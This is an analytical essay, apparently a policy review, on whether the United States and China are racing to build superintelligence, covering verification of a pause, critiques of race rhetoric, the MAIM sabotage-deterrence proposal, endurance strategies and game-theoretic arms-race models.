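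The argument may fail for both governments if only one of them fears losing control of AI. Suppose Washington does and Beijing does not. Beijing could then see a prisoner's dilemma and race even if Washington held back, and Washington, expecting this, would have reason to race too. Katzke and Futerman avoid the problem by assuming that both governments are rational and well informed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. Governments are more likely to face a rival that will probably race, and whether they should race then depends heavily on the payoffs.

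In an example that Katzke and Futerman themselves give, American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad, so they go ahead. On these figures they would hold back only if they were more than 90% sure that China would too, a far more demanding threshold than the one in nine from the other calculation. *The Manhattan Trap* gives a government no evidence for judging which calculation is closer to its real position.

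Fear may not be enough to stop a race either. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, companies race if the market is large enough, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that each country could give away what it learns about making AI safe, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. This would not require the rival to be afraid or to sign anything. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a rival in a hurry might ignore safety methods that slowed it down, and the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone.

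### Checking that the other side has stopped

The less trust a country needs, the less perfect the inspections have to be. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, for the reasons that lead Vaynman and Volpe to place it in a "dead zone", but they think a superintelligence project would be different. It would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and no part of the economy would depend on it yet, so inspectors could examine it without learning much else. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices in the chips could add to what the satellites found.

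Brundage is less confident that a project would be so easy to recognise, because he doubts that signs visible from outside could alone show whether computers are doing permitted or forbidden work. He suggests that countries account for how they use their chips until the unexplained computing power is too small to matter. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues called in July 2026 for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies would reveal everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That would give outsiders plenty to check but also expose valuable methods to competitors.

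Enforcement is the least developed part of the proposal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit few concrete ideas exist. They mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point and think penalties might have to follow even small violations. Katzke and Futerman suggest that fear of war might be enough to enforce an agreement, but peace would then depend on the threat the agreement is supposed to remove.

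Inspectors may also have only a limited period in which they can detect a project by its large data centres. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many sites or with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years to research and negotiate. If governments wait for a frightening accident before they start, satellites may therefore be able to detect much less by the time an agreement is ready.

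## The case that talk of a race removes options

Some critics doubt that China is racing in the way American officials describe. They think the race is largely a way of talking about events, and that this talk causes much of the harm. Officials who believe they are in a race treat every delay as a defeat, so they stop considering policies that are still open to them.

These critics accept that the two countries compete. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, writes in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, that competition between nations over AI is inevitable. Like Anthropic, she rejects the idea of a finish line. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson add that a lead in AI is hard to keep because knowledge spreads to competitors. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning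 model, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades, but those leads rest on factories and manufacturing skill, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm.

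Believing in a finish line may make restraint look riskier. Without one, a six-month delay would put a country six months behind, and it might catch up later. Officials who expect the first country across the line to rule the others will see the same delay as a permanent loss. They would be repeating Nicholson's mistake over the Seistan railway, when he never considered that neither country might build. Arbel and Tokson think that if officials dropped the race metaphor, they would again consider shared safety standards, a more measured pace and agreements on military AI.

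### Does the spending look like an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre tested the "arms race" label against a formal definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by military competition between them rather than by domestic factors. The countries also had to have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defence policies that depended heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10% and sometimes as high as 25%.

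Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race in their capabilities and policies, but that their spending was far too low. Bloomberg Government had identified $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7% of the total. Private companies invested far more, but mostly in things other than weapons. Scharre compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which made countries more powerful mainly by making them richer.

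The share seems to have risen only a little since. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition" over which military can use the technology best. At that share, doubling AI spending in a year would add only about one percentage point to the growth of the Pentagon's budget. AI spending alone therefore could not produce the growth Wallace had in mind.

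This is weaker support for Scharre's conclusion in 2025 and 2026 than it may appear. A rough share for one country does not show how fast spending is growing, and outsiders have no comparable figure for China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's requests for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This growth of roughly 31% a year is well above Wallace's threshold if applied to AI alone, although spending on any new technology grows quickly from a small base. Software also costs less than ships, so armed forces could change how they fight without spending enough to fail Scharre's test.

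Meanwhile, American policy has moved towards racing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him predicting that military AI "is going to be a race" and arguing that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

Scharre did see dangers in the competition. He described it as an ordinary security dilemma, in which one military automates to react faster and others then feel less safe and automate too. He also thought that a mistaken belief in a race could lead armed forces to skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Because the pressure came from a funding deadline, the case is evidence that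 haste is dangerous, but not that rivalry causes it.

### Who says China is racing?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, went further in a 2026 book chapter called "The most dangerous fiction". In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he wrote that the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

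Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors then traced how technology companies had used the story. One of them, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, presents much of the work in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told members of Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one, while his company was winning Pentagon contracts. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and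 now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

In the debate over selling chips to China, companies on both sides appeal to the race. Anthropic wants tight export controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and maintains that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Under President Biden, officials who feared that AGI was close chose to deny China the chips. David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser, preferred that China run its AI systems on American chips rather than make its own. Talk of a race therefore left two opposite policies available, and mainly discouraged people from asking whether the United States had to be in a race at all.

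A company can profit from a true claim, so none of this proves the story false. Liu accepts that some of its advocates are sincere. She also dates American fears to 2017, when China's government published its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, so the companies' story had some factual basis. China has an interest in the argument too. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese centre for security studies, call the race narrative "deeply misleading", a conclusion that suits a government that wants export controls lifted.

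### What China appears to want

China's public plans fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's account better than the idea of a race. According to Transformer, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not choose a particular path. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", so it need not mean the human-level machine that American laboratories hope to build.

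Beijing's actions have been similar. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke found no sign of a huge state project to build AGI, and reported that most of the government's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon. Liu adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project would need. The new Five-Year Plan gives the government more control over where companies build data centres, but that falls well short of pooling their chips.

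Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Liu replies that they spend far less on it than American companies do. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up. Alibaba can pay for research out of its other businesses, so it fits her argument less well. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of one trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The travel advice suggests that the government worries about what its researchers might reveal abroad, and that it sees AI as more than a way to raise productivity.

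This picture had not changed much by October 2026, when Rendall and colleagues wrote that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". A government with a secret programme would be unlikely to mention it in a five-year plan. But a programme large enough to overtake the American laboratories would be hard to hide, so the lack of visible signs is some evidence that China does not have one.

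How long China's restraint lasts may depend on the reasons for it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Liu that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they would be unwise to bet everything on scale. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Better chips might change little if scientific doubt is holding China back, but if the reason is the chip shortage, China may start racing as soon as it can.

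### Selling the H200

The Trump administration has twice allowed chip sales to China that a government bent on reaching AGI first would be expected to forbid. In 2025, the year of its "Winning the Race" plan, it let Nvidia resume selling China its H20 chip, which angered national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). That December, Trump also approved exports of the more powerful H200. Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* reports that the terms included a 25% fee and that critics said the sale compromised national security.

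Rendall and colleagues take the decision as evidence that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. This seems right about a race to AGI. If the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, no fee would be worth the risk of helping China build it first. But several of Trump's advisers do not expect AGI soon. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so selling chips to China can count as racing. Trump himself was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in 2026, after the sale.

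The H200 decision also counts against the idea that race talk removes options. Washington had spent years describing chips as the way to hold China back, yet Trump could still allow the sale. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues listed it among several steps that loosened the controls. They saw no Chinese race to superintelligence ten months after it, but this is little evidence about what China would do with more computing power, because ten months is a short time and permission to export chips does not by itself put them in Chinese data centres.

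### How the story could come true

A race can be self-fulfilling once one country speeds up its AI programme, but talk alone may be enough to start one. If American leaders announce that they intend to dominate AI, Chinese officials who had mainly been thinking about using it in factories and hospitals have to plan for a rival with that aim. Their preparations then look like proof that China was racing all along. Arbel and Tokson say that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold.

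*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how evidence can feed this process. It compares what American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek after the company released its R1 model. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced capabilities that Nvidia could sell to China under the export controls of the time. American officials took the model's success as proof that the controls had gaps and needed tightening. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua took it as proof that a blockade meant to "strangle" Chinese industry had failed, and that sanctions only pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Each government saw R1's success as a reason to continue what it was already doing. Many internet users responded differently. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed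 out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

This comparison shows how people interpreted an event, but not how much their interpretations changed policy. More direct evidence comes from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This was a single remark, though, and the Chinese government was still willing to endorse caution in public. At the same conference, China's premier announced a plan for AI governance that called for safe and controllable AI.

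Talk of a race may also affect other countries. In her essay for the Cambridge anthology, the economist Diane Coyle warns that the arms-race metaphor makes middle powers' interest in AI seem a matter of choosing a side. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises the essay.

### Would China look less threatening under another name?

The obvious reply is that governments react to what rivals can do, whatever anyone calls it, and Jervis's security dilemma does not depend on rhetoric. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which topped a popular coding benchmark and cost less than its competitors. *FP! Week In Review #41* mentions an Axios headline that China had "just erased America's AI lead". Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang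 describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and think that "arms race dynamics are already observable" (*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, 2026). A defence ministry would have to respond to these developments even if nobody had ever used the word "race".

This reply is strong for weapons, since a drone that selects its own targets threatens the soldiers beneath it whatever it is called. It is weaker for most of what people call the AI race, because someone has to decide whether a cheap coding model is a military threat or a commercial one. Statistics do not settle the matter. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that there are enough statistics about AI to support almost any story if they are selected carefully. For example, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between American and Chinese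 models, once estimated at 12 to 14 months, has shrunk to two or three. An official who believes the race has a finish line would find that alarming, but Asia Society uses the figure to argue that denying China chips cannot preserve a lead and that Washington should stop planning as if it could.

The politics of 2026 suggest that race talk restricts some people much more than others. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists that spring to call for international cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Transformer notes that within about a week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in charge.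 By November, Trump and Xi Jinping were preparing to continue a dialogue on AI in Shenzhen. Leaders who constantly talk about winning may be freer to negotiate, because opponents will find it harder to call them soft on China.

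## The case for deterrence and endurance over winning

Supporters of racing want the United States to win, and many of their critics want it and its rival to agree to stop. Some strategists think a state can be safe without a victory or an agreement. It could deter its rival by threatening to wreck any project that seemed likely to bring dominance, or it could prepare to withstand the shock if the rival achieved dominance first.

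### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known version of the threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time. They share Aschenbrenner's belief that a country with the only superintelligence could overpower everyone else. But they think the rival's temptation to strike first, which Aschenbrenner treats as a danger on the way to victory, could deter both sides from seeking victory.

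If the United States came close to building a superintelligence by itself, China's survival would depend on American restraint if the Americans kept control of the system, and China might perish along with everyone else if they lost it. No American promise could remove that threat, so Chinese leaders would have good reason to stop the project before it was finished. They would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as degrading the training of a model. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and power stations, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. American leaders can foresee this and would expect to lose the project and perhaps end up in a war, so they would hold back, and China would hold back for the same reason.

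Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to sabotage a project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think the threat is credible because the most advanced AI is easy to damage. The data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips has a few fragile links.

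MAIM is partly a prediction about what states will do and partly advice on how to make that behaviour less dangerous. The advice is for governments to tell each other which projects they would attack, escalate in steps so that the other side can back down, avoid fortifying their own data centres too heavily, and allow inspections. The threat of sabotage could provide the enforcement that treaty proposals lack. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary governments would accept inspections out of goodwill, but think they might accept them to avoid sabotage.

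### Seeing a breakthrough in time

Critics doubt that a government could tell when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible before it lands and easy to trace, whereas progress in AI is gradual and may be hidden. A developer can use what strategists call salami slicing, adding computing power and automation in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

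Hendrycks and his co-authors do suggest drawing the line at "intelligence recursion," when AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which anyone could react, because automated researchers might produce a decisive weapon before a rival noticed them. He makes this argument in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that this is long enough to disrupt it.

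Events since then suggest that states may approach the line without a crisis. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents were already crucial to AI engineering, and that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress were arguably visible. The work was not yet fully autonomous, so nobody had clearly crossed the line. But it is hard to say which further step should prompt a Chinese government to attack.

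Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, for example, and a model can improve considerably after its main training. A foreign intelligence agency knows even less. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

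Defenders of MAIM answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because a laboratory can automate its research without anyone outside noticing, while a national blackout would be obvious.

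A rival also has to believe that superintelligence is possible. Delaney warns in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if Chinese doubts about language models are mistaken, Beijing may not see the danger until it is too late for sabotage.

### What sabotage could achieve

A government that did recognise the danger might only be able to delay its rival. Engineers who discover a corrupted training run can return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI chips are spread across many sites and companies. Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players act out a race to superintelligence. The American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other, but both keep building, more slowly.

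Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised the further problem that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. If that is the whole penalty, the state may as well pursue the project. Attacks on targets other than AI would increase the penalty but also make war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival has to pay for protection with money it could have spent on research. It may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and if it fortifies its laboratories and refuses to talk, it reveals its intentions. Their argument only requires deterrence to last for some years, until governments can set up a more reliable system of inspection. That makes delay valuable, provided governments use the time to negotiate.

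Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, and attacking them would do more lasting damage. But states would have to forgo much of the ordinary benefit of advanced AI for a time, including uses that threaten nobody.

### Attacks between nuclear powers

The American nuclear threat against cyberattackers, which the first Trump administration included in a 2018 policy review, could also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might risk American domination rather than risk a nuclear war by attacking American data centres. American leaders might assume a Chinese threat was a bluff.

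Better security could make the problem worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if laboratories became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. This is hard to reconcile with the strategy's aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because laboratories that foreign spies can enter may also be open to criminals.

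Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after absorbing an attack (a second strike), so neither could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM makes attacking first the policy. He and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough that it could easily misread.

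Hendrycks and Khoja think such criticism blames MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. On their view, governments will be tempted to attack anyway, and agreed steps and warnings would make the attacks less reckless. This is a good reply if governments would in fact attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, gives some reason to doubt that they would. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

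This complicates the case for MAIM, which relies on the country that is behind to strike. If the leader is more likely to attack, the danger may be greatest after the breakthrough, when the threat of sabotage has already failed to prevent it. But Burdette and Demelash studied military action, so their finding doesn't rule out covert sabotage, which is cheaper and easier to deny.

Leaders' beliefs about AI also matter. The newsletter Import AI concluded from the study that explaining to policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. The advice on this conflicts. Delaney's suggested measures for those who favour MAIM include raising China's concern about a race, while Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces.

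Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, and the data centres were not on American soil, so the attacks are little evidence of whether China would start a war over a training run.

Delaney roughly estimated the probability of each step. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he thought it was 60% likely to delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, the United States was 60% likely to back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three steps happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is more likely than not.

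### Three ways to avert an attack

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to discourage sabotage into three approaches that states can combine: denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, by hiding facilities, hardening them, shooting down missiles or keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. It can also include striking the attacker's weapons first, though this risks war. Defences work even if nobody believes a threat, but the state pays for them in advance, and an enemy can attack whichever weak point remains. Some attacks on AI would also be so cheap that a rival might try them even with little chance of success.

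Punishment may cost less, since the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. But a country losing the race might welcome damage to both AI industries, so the threat would have to be worse than similar damage in return. The worse the punishment, the harder it is to believe that a government would carry it out over a few damaged servers. An attacker that expects to stay anonymous also has little reason to fear retaliation.

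Reassurance tries to make peace more attractive than attack. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel much the same desperation that drove Japan into a disastrous war in 1941. To reassure them, the United States could share technology, be more open about its plans, or deliberately leave its AI industry exposed, as MAIM recommends. But sharing technology may also make China more capable of attacking, and a promise of future benefits is as easy to break as a threat.

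A government cannot maximize both its protection and the reassurance that its vulnerability gives rivals. Mueller therefore favours measures that support one approach without undermining the others, above all better ways to trace a hidden attack to its source. Spare capacity is another such measure because it threatens nobody, though companies may resist the expense.

### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

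In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a national strategy on similar ideas. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and develop countermeasures to whatever new weapons its rivals build with AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The strategy is meant to help the country avoid disaster however AGI arrives and leave its leaders as many long-term options as possible. A country that can absorb a surprise has less reason to panic, as does one whose nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate.

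A strategy of winning requires the United States to reach AGI first, profit quickly, escape attack, keep its monopoly and manage the upheaval at home. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that it can count on all of this, according to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous online review of their proposal. They propose a new agency to develop countermeasures and an intelligence centre to watch for dangerous military uses of AI. The reviewer thinks they underestimate the cost and contradict themselves by relying on this centre while criticising MAIM for expecting spies to recognise when AGI is near. The two tasks do differ, since most weapons have to leave the laboratory before they can hurt anyone. But there may be little to see of a cyberweapon until it is used.

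Mazarr proposes a similar strategy for the whole of society. Each power would promise not to attack the other's AI, invest enough to stay close, and protect its infrastructure and population against AI accidents and misuse. Jackson (2026) adds an economic reason in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. If AI accidents are normal, a country that copes with them better keeps more of AI's benefits, and even a modest advantage could become decisive over time.

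All this assumes that a country that falls behind will have time to respond. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and in many small steps, because scientists will still have to test discoveries and factories will still have to make things. If AI improves itself very quickly, enduring the transition may only postpone defeat. James Fearon argues that a well-prepared nuclear power could still retaliate, in which case even that defeat would not be total. Endurance also gives a state no way to stop a reckless rival from losing control of a superintelligence, which MAIM is at least meant to prevent.

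In the race view, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. MAIM lowers the payoff for racing alone. If the prospect of sabotage cut it to 2.5, a state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. Endurance raises the payoff for holding back alone. If preparation lifted it to 2.5, a state could hold back even while its rival raced, which is the freedom to wait that Jervis valued most. But racing alone would still yield 4, so the temptation to dominate would remain.

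MAIM therefore protects some options by removing another. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States may not want to give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. Weaker states would also gain a kind of veto. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use it, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. So an understanding between Washington and Beijing might not be enough to protect their laboratories.

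The proposals conflict most directly over whether to fortify data centres. Mueller sees a protected data centre as mostly defensive, like one of Jervis's forts, while Hendrycks and his co-authors think heavy protection can look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Governments could try to combine the two approaches by hardening power grids, hospitals and communications while leaving the most advanced AI projects exposed. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily leave its projects exposed, because its AI industry is very large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies.

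## When hostility removes an option: what the models show

All four views make claims about what a frightened or ambitious government would do next, and mathematical models can test whether those claims are consistent. A modeller represents hostility as a number, raises it, and checks which outcomes remain stable. In game theory, an outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither side would do better by changing course alone. A stable outcome is close to a feasible option, since a government that would gain by breaking a pause probably won't keep it. In this strict sense, hostility removes an option when restraint is stable at low hostility but unstable at higher hostility, with everything else unchanged. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

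### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist who studied the causes of war, devised the classic model of an arms race in the first half of the twentieth century. Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two similar rivals. They change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

A country builds more arms in response to its rival's arms, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The burden of its own arms slows its buildup, and *a* measures this fatigue. The grievance *g* is a constant push that does not depend on the rival's arms, by which Richardson meant old injuries and ambitions. In the AI competition, *g* would also cover whatever American companies build to beat each other.

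Suppose *k* is 1, *a* is 2 and *g* is 10, and both countries start with no arms. They build quickly at first, then slow down as the burden grows. Each has 6.3 units after one year and 9.5 after three, and each settles at 10, which is *g*/(*a* − *k*). If the grievance, *g*, doubles to 20, each settles at 20, so more hostility of this kind makes the race more expensive but does not keep it from ending.

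If the reaction and the fatigue swap values, so that *k* is 2 and *a* is 1, each country has 17 units after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three, and neither ever stops. Reaction and fatigue therefore determine whether the race settles or runs away, while the grievance only raises the level. The settling point rises steeply as the reaction approaches the fatigue, which gives some warning of a runaway race. With fatigue at 2 and the grievance at 10, the settling point is 10 when the reaction is 1, 20 when it is 1.5 and 100 when it is 1.9, and there is none when it reaches 2.

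One country can sometimes stop a runaway race by itself. When the two countries differ, the race settles if the product of their reaction strengths is less than the product of their fatigues. Suppose both have a fatigue of 1 and a grievance of 10, but one reacts with a strength of 2 and the other with only 0.4. The race settles, but the less reactive country ends up with 70 units of arms to its rival's 150, and many governments would not accept having less than half their rival's arms.

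Goodwill, which is a negative grievance, does not always prevent an arms race between two countries that react strongly to each other. With *k* at 2, *a* at 1 and *g* at −10, they disarm if each starts with 9 units and race without limit if each starts with 11. Their attitudes are the same in both cases, but at 11 units they are already too heavily armed for goodwill to stop the race.

These equations, however, do not model choice. Richardson thought they described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Game theory models what happens when people do consider their options.

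### A prize for coming first

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for RAND, presents a simple game. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace, which is the cautious option, and accelerating at the expense of safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents disasters such as loss of control or the spread of new weapons.

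Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, and coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second. The country therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds *c* and a trust dilemma if *c* is larger. The table shows one example of each, with *A* at 10, *x* at 0.3 and *c* at 1.

| Outcome for one country | Formula | *B* = 2 | *B* = 6 |
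|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Both hold back | (*A* + *B*)/2 | 6 | 8 |
| Both race | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* | 5 | 7 |
| It holds back alone | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 3.4 | 6.2 |

When *B* is 2, racing alone is better than mutual restraint, so restraint collapses even though both countries prefer it to a mutual race. When *B* is 6, mutual restraint is better than racing alone, and two countries that trust each other can keep to it. A mutual race is stable in both cases.

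Abraham and colleagues describe *B* as what a country gains from adopting AGI that another has developed. Hostility would lower *B*, because a friendly winner might sell its medicines and software to the loser, while a hostile one could withhold them or use AGI to coerce the loser. The two columns differ only in the loser's prospects, and this difference is enough to remove an option.

Hostility also weakens restraint before removing it. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is the better choice if *q* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. With *B* at 8, a government needs to be more than 40% confident that its rival will hold back, and with *B* at 6, more than 80%. At 5, the two choices are equally good even if the government is certain its rival will hold back, and below 5, racing is better however much it trusts its rival. So restraint is stable in the model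 in the second column of the table, but two governments that distrust each other would probably still race. Katzke and Futerman's threshold of one in nine depends on much more favourable payoffs.

Governments could recover the option while remaining hostile. If caution slowed them less, so that *x* was 0.4 instead of 0.3, restraint would be stable even with *B* at 2. But in this game, a country that expects its rival to race will race too, however great the danger. A second racer adds nothing to *c*, so the country would face all of *c* either way, and racing would improve its chances. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that players' choices could change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

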